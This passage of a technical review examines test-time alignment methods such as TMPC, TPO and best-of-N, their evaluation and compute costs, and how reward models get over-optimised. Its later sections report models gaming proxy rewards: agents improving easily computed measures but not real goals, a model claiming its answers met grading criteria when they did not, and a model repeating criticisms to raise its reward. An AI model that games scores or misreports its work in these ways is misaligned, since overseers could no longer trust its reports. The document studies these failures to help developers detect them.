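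Wang and colleagues also claim parity with GPT-4o in English. The two scores are nearly equal, but TMPC trails on other measures. On COMET-KIWI, which rates a translation without a human reference, GPT-4o scores 73.06 and TMPC 68.00. On BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, they score 27.77 and 15.76. TMPC's BLEU score is even below the base model's 20.74. Wang and colleagues regard BLEU as an auxiliary measure that correlates poorly with human judgment, and an excellent but free translation can share few phrases with the reference. Still, a claim to match a much larger model should hold on more than one metric.

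The scoring rule explains why the English results are so close at the top. Each unaligned window counts as zero, so if a share $u$ of the windows is unaligned and the rest average $q$, the score is roughly

$$\text{score} \approx (1-u)\,q$$

The base model scored 84.36 with 10.47% unaligned, which gives $q = 94.2$. The same calculation gives 94.6 for TMPC, 94.7 for GPT-4o, 94.3 for best-of-60 and 93.9 for SFT. Even ARGS, which scored only 63.99 with 31.53% unaligned, gets 93.5. By this estimate, almost all of TMPC's ten-point gain in English comes from no longer skipping or inventing sentences, rather than from better translation of the sentences the base model already translated.

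That is still a real improvement, because a translation with a tenth of its sentences missing or made up is a bad one. But it is narrower than it looks from the scores, and simpler methods could achieve much of it. In German, TMPC's aligned windows average about 94.0 and DPO's 93.5, so TMPC's lower overall score there comes from the sentences it still leaves unmatched.

### Why sixty attempts can be worse than one

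Best-of-60 scores 6.2 points below the base model in German and 1.4 points below it in Russian. This suggests that the reward model often ranks translations poorly, since choosing the best of 60 should otherwise be no worse than taking the first.

The two languages seem to have different problems. In German, the unaligned share rises from 4.43% to 10.78%, so the reward model apparently gave higher scores to translations with skipped or added sentences. (The results also list 10.78 as best-of-60's BLEU score in German, which could be a copying error. The figure is plausible as an unaligned share because it gives an average of 92.7 for the aligned windows, close to the base model's 93.1.) In Russian, the unaligned share hardly changes, but the aligned windows get worse, with their average falling from about 90.1 to 88.3. BLEU drops from 8.30 to 5.02.

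The COMET-KIWI score for the Russian translations, however, rose from 34.32 to 48.93. The reward model learned from MetricX, which, like COMET-KIWI, works without a human reference. Selection may therefore have found translations that score well on this kind of metric but differ from the human references. Wang and colleagues doubt that COMET-KIWI is reliable for Russian, so it's unclear whether the translations are worse or just unlike the references. Both metrics fell for German.

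The training data probably explains the reward model's mistakes. MetricX rated GPT-4o's translation best for 63% of the English passages but for 91% of the German and Russian ones. Llama's was best only 82 times in German and 32 times in Russian. The reward model's validation accuracy was 88.53%, but a model can do very well on such pairs by learning to recognize GPT-4o's translations. It had few examples relevant to ranking 60 translations by the same Llama model, which is a different and harder task.

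TMPC uses the same reward model and still improves in both languages, perhaps because it relies less on the score, which it uses to keep decent spans and, at the end, to choose among about a dozen drafts. The prompt also places each span next to its source sentence, which makes it harder for the base model to skip a sentence.

### Programs

MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, each with a few tests that a correct program must pass. TMPC solved 61% of them. It uses the tests both to guide its search and to score the result, so this figure is not comparable with the usual score for a single attempt. TMPC writes one program at the start and three in each of five rounds, which gives it up to 16 chances to pass the tests. A model with a 10% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, without any planning.

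The natural baseline is therefore to write 16 independent programs and keep the one that passes the most tests. A better design would also divide the tests, using some for the search and the rest for the final score, because repeated selection on the same few tests makes it more likely that a wrong program passes them all by luck. The published prompt leaves out the tests, which protects against the worst form of cheating, writing the expected answers into the program.

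Some developers have tests when they write a program, and a search guided by those tests is useful to them. The program will probably fail more often on new inputs than on the tests used to select it.

### What the segments contribute

The "best draft fed back" rows come from an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to see how much it matters. This one removes the segment scores and the subgoal buffer. On HH-RLHF, the reduced version's reward is 0.52 below TMPC's and slightly below best-of-10's, and in Russian translation it leaves almost a fifth of the sentences unaligned. An 8-billion-parameter model revising a single draft can evidently make it worse. Li and colleagues likewise saw scores fall when they ran TPO on the same model.

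This supports the buffer as a whole but not the idea of selecting good segments. TMPC doesn't score the segments of a long answer separately, so its advantage there must come from something else, such as starting each rewrite from several drafts instead of one. The ablation removes the buffer and the segment scores together, so it can't separate their effects. A version that kept the buffer but filled it with segments chosen at random from the top drafts would show whether the selection matters.

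In another comparison, Wang and colleagues tested whether subgoals in translation need flexible boundaries. They had the base model translate each passage and then rewrite every sentence separately. They also ran Tower-7B, a language model specialised in translation, one sentence at a time.

| | English | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whole passage | 84.4 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
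| Same model, each sentence rewritten | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Same model with TMPC | 94.6 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Tower-7B, sentence by sentence | 92.8 | 91.1 | 92.5 |

Rewriting sentence by sentence achieves 74% to 81% of TMPC's improvement without subgoals, a buffer or any planning. This makes sense if the base model's main fault is skipping sentences, since a program that handles every sentence in turn can't easily skip one. TMPC scores 0.7 to 1.9 points higher. Some of that difference may come from smoother connections between sentences, as Wang and colleagues argue, though COMET scores only three sentences at a time and doesn't measure how a whole passage reads. In Russian, the specialised 7-billion-parameter model beats TMPC by a point with one pass over the text. Someone who mainly needs translations may be able to improve them with less computation by picking a better base model.

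Wang and colleagues also tested how much TMPC depends on an accurate reward model. After three rounds, the average reward on HH-RLHF was 4.332 with a weaker reward model and 4.457 with noisy scores, compared with 4.595 under normal conditions. It rose with every round in both cases. The lower figure is about the same as best-of-20's with the original reward model and far above the base model's 2.95, so moderate scoring errors reduce the benefit without removing it. These tests cover only mild errors. Random noise raises the scores of some bad answers and lowers those of others, so much of it averages out over several rounds, but a consistent preference for long answers would favor them in every round.

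### Were the competitors at their best?

TMPC was often compared with methods run under conditions that didn't suit them. Li and colleagues had already reported that TPO fails on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with HH-RLHF prompts, and Wang and colleagues tested it on that model and dataset. They also sampled three answers per round instead of the usual five and limited TPO to two rounds on HH-RLHF because the graphics card ran out of memory. A win under those conditions shows that TMPC is the better choice for a small model, but it isn't evidence about the 70-billion-parameter models on which TPO did well. TPO's weakness on the small model also depends on the task, since it scored higher than TMPC on Russian translation with the same base model.

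RE-Control had a similar problem because its value function did not train well with the reward model for HH-RLHF, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Its results on long answers mostly reflect that failure, though the value function worked properly for translation. ARGS and RAIN both scored below the unguided base model on HH-RLHF. RAIN never uses the reward model, so there was little reason to expect it to earn a high reward. ARGS does use the reward model, but on unfinished text, and a model trained on replies of about 1,024 tokens may be especially poor at scoring the first twenty tokens.

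The fine-tuned baselines are also rather weak. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its preferred replies come from older models than Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning on them taught the base model to write worse answers, with a reward of −0.91 and a diversity of 0.314. DPO does better, but it made only one pass over 6,000 pairs of those old replies and trained only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues compared against a DPO model trained on its own model's answers to 64,000 prompts.

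The DPO model also generated one answer per prompt, whereas TMPC generated ten and returned the best. Applying best-of-10 to the DPO model would give a more informative comparison. Best-of-10 raised the base model's average reward by 1.23. A fine-tuned model's answers usually vary less, so it would gain less, but the DPO model would need just over half of that increase to match TMPC.

An answer of 1,024 tokens has about 750 words, which is long for a chatbot reply but short for a report. Wang and colleagues chose the prompts by the length of the old preferred replies, and some of them hardly need a long answer. For example, the drafts the paper shows for the question about the first Renaissance fair have two to five sentences. Nothing in these tests resembles the 5,000-word stories that WriteHERE planned, or a report on electric buses in which the costs section has to agree with the charging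 section. TMPC's fixed division into three segments would also work differently on a 5,000-word report, because each segment would be longer than any complete answer in the test.

### Time per answer

Wang and colleagues measured how long each method took to generate one HH-RLHF answer. All the methods ran on an RTX 6000 Ada graphics card except GenARM, which needed the larger memory of an H200.

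| Method | Seconds per answer | Multiple of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 1 |
| GenARM (faster card) | 16 | 2 |
| RE-Control | 40 | 5 |
| TPO, two rounds | 90 | 11 |
| TMPC, three rounds | 108 | 14 |
| TPO, four rounds | 148 | 19 |
| ARGS | 363 | 45 |
| RAIN | 1,930 | 241 |

A card running continuously would generate 10,800 ordinary answers a day, 800 with TMPC and 45 with RAIN. GenARM and RE-Control are fast because each generates only one answer, guided by a trained component. It is unclear how much of GenARM's speed comes from the faster card. TPO's times are longer than necessary because Wang and colleagues removed vLLM, a library that speeds up text generation, to fit their cards' memory and to treat TPO and TMPC alike. Li and colleagues' own version of TPO uses vLLM. TPO with four rounds needed two cards.

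The table omits best-of-N, the most important competitor. Generating ten answers one after another at eight seconds each would take about 80 seconds, and 20 would take about 160, plus a little time for scoring. TMPC's ten answers take 108 seconds because the model must also process the segments in its prompt. Each round adds about 33 seconds, so a single round would finish after roughly 41 seconds with the same average reward as best-of-20. By this count, TMPC is clearly more efficient.

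If there is enough memory to write several answers at once, best-of-20 could be faster than TMPC, finishing in little more than the eight seconds a single answer takes. TMPC can write the three drafts of a round at the same time, but each round has to wait for the one before, so three rounds take at least 32 seconds. Best-of-N is therefore the better choice when there is spare hardware and the user is impatient, while TMPC is better on a single card.

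### When fine-tuning takes less computation

A fine-tuned model answers as fast as the base model, so fine-tuning pays off once enough people have used it. Let $C$ be the computation for training, $c_{\text{test}}$ the computation for one answer with a test-time method, and $c_{\text{one}}$ the computation for one ordinary answer. The two approaches have used equal amounts after

$$n = \frac{C}{c_{\text{test}} - c_{\text{one}}}$$

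answers. Li and colleagues supply most of the numbers for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training it with DPO took about 72,840 PFLOPs, a PFLOP being $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, and TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query. They describe the computation for a query as less than 0.01% of that for training, but their figures give 0.013%. More to the point, the comparison sets one query against a training run that serves all later queries. Dividing 72,840 by 9.3 gives a break-even point of about 7,800 queries.

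Two corrections raise this figure. First, the fine-tuned model also uses computation to answer. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 0.57 PFLOPs to process 4,096 tokens, the limit that Li and colleagues assumed for TPO. Subtracting this from TPO's 9.3 PFLOPs raises the break-even point to about 8,300 queries.

The other correction is larger but less certain. Li and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 64,000 prompts to make the training data, but their compute estimate for DPO seems to cover only the training itself. If all 320,000 answers had run to 2,048 tokens, generating them would have taken another 92,000 PFLOPs, and the break-even point would be about 19,000 queries. Most answers are much shorter, so the true break-even point is probably well below that.

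For a public service that receives 1,000 queries a day, fine-tuning would use less computation in total after 8,300 to 19,000 queries, or eight to nineteen days. A person who asks 20 questions a day would need more than a year to reach even the lower figure. The calculation applies separately to each preference. A company that wanted a different style for each of 100 clients would have to train 100 versions, and each client would have to send thousands of queries before fine-tuning used less computation for that client.

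Even when TPO and DPO use the same amount of computation, the quality of their responses can differ. After two rounds of TPO, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored much higher on Arena-Hard than the DPO model, so a user who needs the higher score can't save computation by choosing DPO.

The calculation also assumes that a suitable reward model already exists. Li and colleagues used an existing one, but Wang and colleagues trained one for each task. For HH-RLHF, they trained it on the same 6,000 pairs as the DPO model, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. DPO training takes somewhat more computation because it also has to run the starting model for comparison. However, each TMPC answer takes 14 times as long as a DPO answer. When a developer has preference data but no reward model, test-time alignment therefore saves little computation on training, and its slower answers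 cancel that saving after a modest number of answers. It can still be worthwhile because it gives better answers or because one reward model can guide many different base models.

Fine-tuning is the better choice when a preference is stable and widely shared and the developer has access to the weights, or when an answer has to appear within seconds. It may be the only choice when the base model lacks the necessary ability, because TMPC can only bring out behavior that the model already supports, as *Plan2Align* acknowledges. In German, training on 6,000 good translations in three languages helped more than TMPC's repeated drafts from a model that is weak in the language.

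Test-time alignment makes more sense for private models, preferences that vary between users, and occasional documents worth a two-minute wait. It also works well with preference training, since TPO improved Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct even after that training. A developer could fine-tune for preferences all users share and use the extra rounds only for the few answers that matter most.

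## When the score is wrong

A search for the highest score finds good answers, but it also finds answers that the reward model overrates. The more candidates a program compares, the more inflated the winner's score is likely to be. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. The effect becomes harmful when the score rises while quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it probably happened with the German translations chosen by best-of-60.

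### How much of the gain is real

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The best of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the best of ten answers has an expected score of $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.18$. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

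$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. The true quality of the winner is therefore 1.09. The best of 100 has an expected score of 3.55 and a true quality of 1.77.

Half of the apparent gain is false, but quality still rises with every extra answer. A perfect score would have reached 1.54 and 2.51, so the errors reduce the possible gain by about 29%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which the reward model adds the same constant to every score. All the scores are then wrong, but their order is still right, so best-of-N picks the same answers.

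Quality falls only if the errors are worst among the highest scores. Suppose one in 1,000 answers to the question about red wine on a wool carpet is long, confident and well organised, but recommends bleach. The reward model gives these answers a score of 8, but their true quality is −1. The other answers follow the bell curves above.

| | Score, independent errors | Quality, independent errors | Score, with bleach answers | Quality, with bleach answers |
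|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.07 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.51 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | 0.21 |

The program has a 1% chance of drawing at least one bleach answer if it draws ten answers, a 10% chance with 100, and a 63% chance with 1,000. It returns a bleach answer whenever it draws one. Quality therefore peaks at around 100 answers and then falls sharply, while the score keeps rising.

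An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly reveal the problem, because the bleach answers are so rare that they raise its mean squared error by only about 8%. Limiting the distance from the base model would help here, because it restricts how far the search can favor rare answers. But as Wahi points out, distance doesn't reliably indicate danger in general. If a reward model overrates long answers and the base model already writes plenty of them, the search can exploit the error without moving far.

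### Coverage and pessimism

Huang and colleagues work out how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. Their bounds depend on the reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, averaged over answers from the base model, and on a number called the coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the better distribution of answers that the method tries to match. In the three-draft example, the base model writes draft C 10% of the time, so if $\rho$ always returns draft C, the coefficient is 10. A low value means the base model already writes the good answers fairly often.

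They prove that for any method, there are cases where the true reward falls short of $\rho$'s by at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however much computation the method uses. For best-of-N, assuming that true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, they show that the shortfall is at most about

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

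up to constant factors. The left-hand term covers the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The right-hand term covers errors in the score. Best-of-N returns any particular answer at most $N$ times as often as the base model does, so the mean squared error over the answers it returns can be up to $N\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-N really does lose this much, apart from logarithmic factors.

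Even with the ideal $N$, the best-of-N bound shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error. If that error were 1,000 times smaller, the bound would shrink by a factor of 100, while the limit for an ideal method would shrink by a factor of 1,000. The best-of-N bound shrinks more slowly because $N$ controls both how many answers the program sees and how much it relies on their scores.

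Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two:

1. Sample $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the number $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0, (r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1.
3. Go through sampled answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The method's weights grow linearly with the reward, whereas those of the target distribution $\pi^*$ grow exponentially. In the three-draft example at $\beta = 1$, the method returns drafts A, B and C 30%, 45% and 25% of the time, compared with 28%, 38% and 34% under $\pi^*$. If the reward model overrates C and gives it 4 instead of 2, C's share rises to 43% with linear weights and 79% with exponential ones, so the mistake does less damage when the weights are linear.

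With the right $\beta$, the method's shortfall matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, and the guarantee holds as $N$ grows. Quality can still fall from a high early value, but not below the guaranteed level. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows for a real prompt, so a developer has to tune it.

The main tests used right-or-wrong questions. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model, OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.61% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.87%. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.12% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.44%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because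 Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ they found for it but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N.

They expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, which would include most long-form writing, but these experiments don't test that. On GSM8K, replacing the reward model mattered much more than replacing the selection rule.

### Choosing the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues keep simple selection rules and tune how strongly they favor high scores. One such rule, soft best-of-N, draws $N$ answers and returns answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. At $\lambda = 0$ it picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Their variant, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, it nearly matches the target $\pi^*$, with a gap in KL divergence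 of less than 0.01 at equal reward.

Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, which could come from people or a stronger judge. It converts each reward-model score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 and estimates the true quality $q(u)$ at each percentile. The percentile of the answer that best-of-N returns has density $N u^{N-1}$. Differentiating the expected quality with respect to $N$ and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the peak:

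$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In soft best-of-N, favoring high scores more strongly stops improving answers on average when $q(u)$ and $u$ have zero covariance among the answers the program would return.

Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the name is misleading because the theorem allows quality to rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They also claim that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose answers are correct only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 40% for a single answer, 56% for best-of-5, 5% for best-of-50, and almost 100% for best-of-10,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim holds for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as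 the score rises. When a developer can't be sure of that, it is safer to measure the whole curve than to stop at the first peak.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the top few percent. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft selection got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once the methods were choosing from around 50 answers or more.

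In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which played the part of the true reward. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Where the small model's scores pointed the wrong way throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means ignoring the scores altogether. (No people rated these answers, so the test measures one model's mistakes against another's opinion.)

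### Penalising unusual answers

HedgeTune applies one setting to every answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar, on the assumption that the reward model is accurate for typical answers and unreliable for unfamiliar ones.

Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the internal features $T(x,y)$ that one layer of the reward model computes for an answer. The training answers are ordinary samples from the base model and need no labels. The prediction $P(x,y)$ is usually close for familiar text and further off for unusual text, so the program subtracts the squared error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest result:

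$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

Yu and colleagues prove that this beats plain best-of-N in a simplified setting where the true reward is a linear function, under conditions they acknowledge are strong. They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, using up to 512 answers per question. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$, in percent.

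| | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, plain best-of-N's accuracy clearly rises and then falls as the number of answers grows, and caution removes most of the fall. The paper's claimed 15.5% improvement is relative and compares caution's peak accuracy with plain best-of-N's final accuracy. Caution's peak is 3.3 percentage points higher than plain best-of-N's, and its accuracy at 512 answers is 9.6 points higher, which is still a substantial gain.

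On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The small network had trained only on GSM8K answers, so this is an encouraging sign that it transfers to other questions. But it also means much of the benefit comes from choosing typical answers, and part of that benefit may be due to format.

The paper's main example supports this. The prompt requires the final number in a fixed format. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 is long, wrong and in the wrong format. With the penalty, that answer drops to 996th, and a short correct answer in the right format rises from 976th to first. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple-choice, so 1.7% accuracy is well below guessing and suggests that many answers failed on format.

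Enlarging the small network improved its predictions of the features but made the chosen answers worse, because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well. The bigger concern is with essays and stories, where an original answer is also an unusual one, so a penalty that works on arithmetic could make the writing bland. These experiments can't show whether it would.

### When the writer is also the judge

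Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found over-optimisation within five rounds of revision, so it doesn't require hundreds of samples. They used 23 college application essays by human writers. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored and criticised each essay, another rewrote it, and the two repeated this in a shared conversation. Human raters later scored every version using the same criteria, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

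The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both scores kept improving.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the conversation gave scores close to the human ones, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well, and the inflation came from the shared history. When Pan and colleagues gave the writer and the judge different amounts of history, the gap between the judge and the human raters was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores recovered in later rounds.

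These models are old and there were few essays, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. Still, a judge should see only the current draft, which is easy to arrange. TPO and TMPC already work this way, since a separate reward model scores each draft.

Separate scoring isn't enough if the score measures the wrong thing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revised programs using the results of running them. In 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, a set of code for graphics processors, and 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the agent improved the easily computed measure it was working toward without improving the real objective.

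The problem can affect many answers when a developer tunes a prompt that will be reused. Wahi describes an edit to a production prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit copied vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. TMPC's system prompts are also reused, so anyone who tunes them against a reward model takes the same risk.

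### Limits that a high reward must not override

Some mistakes are bad enough that no amount of helpfulness makes up for them. An answer about the carpet might be excellent except for a suggestion to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer can score well even if it is dangerous. Safety methods therefore often use a separate cost model, which scores how harmful a text is.

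Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, combine the two models into the score $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost, and calculate $\lambda$ from a limit $\tau$ on the average cost. Their method, LARA, samples answers to a small set of calibration prompts and minimises

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\right] + \lambda\tau$$

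The derivative of $g$ is $\tau$ minus the average cost under the target distribution for the combined score. Raising $\lambda$ can only lower that average, so a binary search finds the $\lambda$ at which the average cost equals the limit $\tau$.

Suppose that in the three-draft example, draft C is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the others have a cost of 0. At $\beta = 1$, the target returns C 34% of the time. With a limit of 0.2 on the average cost, LARA sets $\lambda$ to 0.74, and C's share falls to 20%. This satisfies the constraint, although one answer in five is still harmful. A limit on the average is therefore better suited to small harms that add up than to single answers that could injure someone.

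Chittepu and colleagues say that this guarantee applies directly to best-of-N and is only a heuristic for token-by-token methods, but best-of-N doesn't follow the target distribution. In the example, C's combined score at $\lambda = 0.74$ is 1.26, still the highest of the three, so best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time, as before. In the paper's experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the calculated $\lambda$ was close to the value at which best-of-N met the limit. A developer should still measure the average cost of the answers that best-of-N returns.

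The theory assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded, and that some way of answering keeps the average cost below the limit. The calibration prompts must also resemble the ones users will send. These conditions don't make the cost model accurate. If it gives the bleach-and-ammonia answer a cost of zero, no value of $\lambda$ will lower that answer's score.

Best-of-N with LARA had the best trade-off among the test-time methods when scored by two outside reward and cost models, though Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method, did better overall. GPT-4o-mini's ratings, however, barely changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the outside models. This is plausible, but the ratings could also have stayed flat because the penalty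 changes the cost model's output more than it changes actual harm. Human ratings of harm could distinguish between these explanations.

InferenceGuard, introduced by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), instead gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts the safety cost of the text as the model writes it. If the budget is 10 and the first two blocks of text have costs of 4 and 3, then 3 remains, and the program rules out a next block with a cost of 5, whatever its reward. (The full formula also discounts later costs.) The program samples several blocks, keeps the best ones that stay within the budget, and continues from those. If it can't score unfinished text, a small network uses the base model's hidden states to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget.

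"Almost surely" means with probability one. Ji and colleagues' theorem covers an ideal policy that solves the planning problem exactly. It requires that costs are never negative and that such a policy exists with a finite expected cost. The theorem doesn't cover the actual program, because the program samples a limited number of blocks and may rely on a trained predictor. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget, compared with 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through safety training.

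The cost model's scores also determine which answers count as within budget, so these figures measure how well the program satisfied that model, not how many answers a person would consider safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) for future work.

Safety costs also add up as a reply gets longer, so a budget that suits a short reply may be too strict for a 5,000-word report, and the easiest way to stay within it is to write less. In tests, ARGS often kept its answers safe by making them very short, and received a poor reward as a result.

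### Checks before relying on a score

The most informative check is to plot quality against the amount of search. A developer can generate 256 answers to each of 100 sample prompts, then draw random subsets of 4, 16 and 64 to estimate what smaller searches would have returned. For TPO or TMPC, the amount of search is the number of rounds. The plot needs to show the guiding score and at least one measure that the search never used. The warning sign is that the independent measure levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. A widening gap alone is normal, as the bell-curve example showed.

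The same pattern appears in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained on a reward model's scores for counselling and creative writing kept earning higher scores after their results on outside benchmarks had begun to fall.

A second reward model is the easiest independent measure to obtain, but it should be trained on different data, and preferably from a different base model, so that the two are less likely to share a bias. The second model also stops being independent once the program uses it to choose answers.

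Changing a judge's instructions can also expose a weakness in its scoring. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training learned to write that its answers met the grading criteria even when the required explanation was missing, and the judge often gave these answers high scores. The scores fell when the judge regraded the suspect answers with instructions not to reward such claims. A developer can run the same check when a model describes its own answers as thorough, verified or complete.

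Human comparison takes more effort, but the procedure Pan and colleagues used is easy to copy. They shuffled all the essays, had three people rate each one, and never showed anyone two versions of the same essay, so the raters couldn't reward a draft for looking like an improvement. A simpler design is to show raters two answers side by side, in random order and without labels. About 400 comparisons give a margin of error of five percentage points. For a subject like carpet cleaning, at least some of the raters should know that bleach damages wool, since a layperson may score a confident answer as highly as the reward model does.

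Length and repetition need separate checks. The developer should record the average answer length at each level of search and compare quality within pairs of similar length. If the advantage from search disappears in those pairs, the search has mostly been finding longer answers. The developer should also check for repeated points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model in training raised one of its rewards by repeating the same criticism, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. Counting repeated phrases catches exact repetition, but a person has to read the report to catch the same point made in different words.

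If quality peaks at 16 answers, the program should generate only 16. The developer should then measure quality again on new prompts, because choosing the highest point on a noisy curve favors points that noise has raised, so the measured quality there is usually too high.
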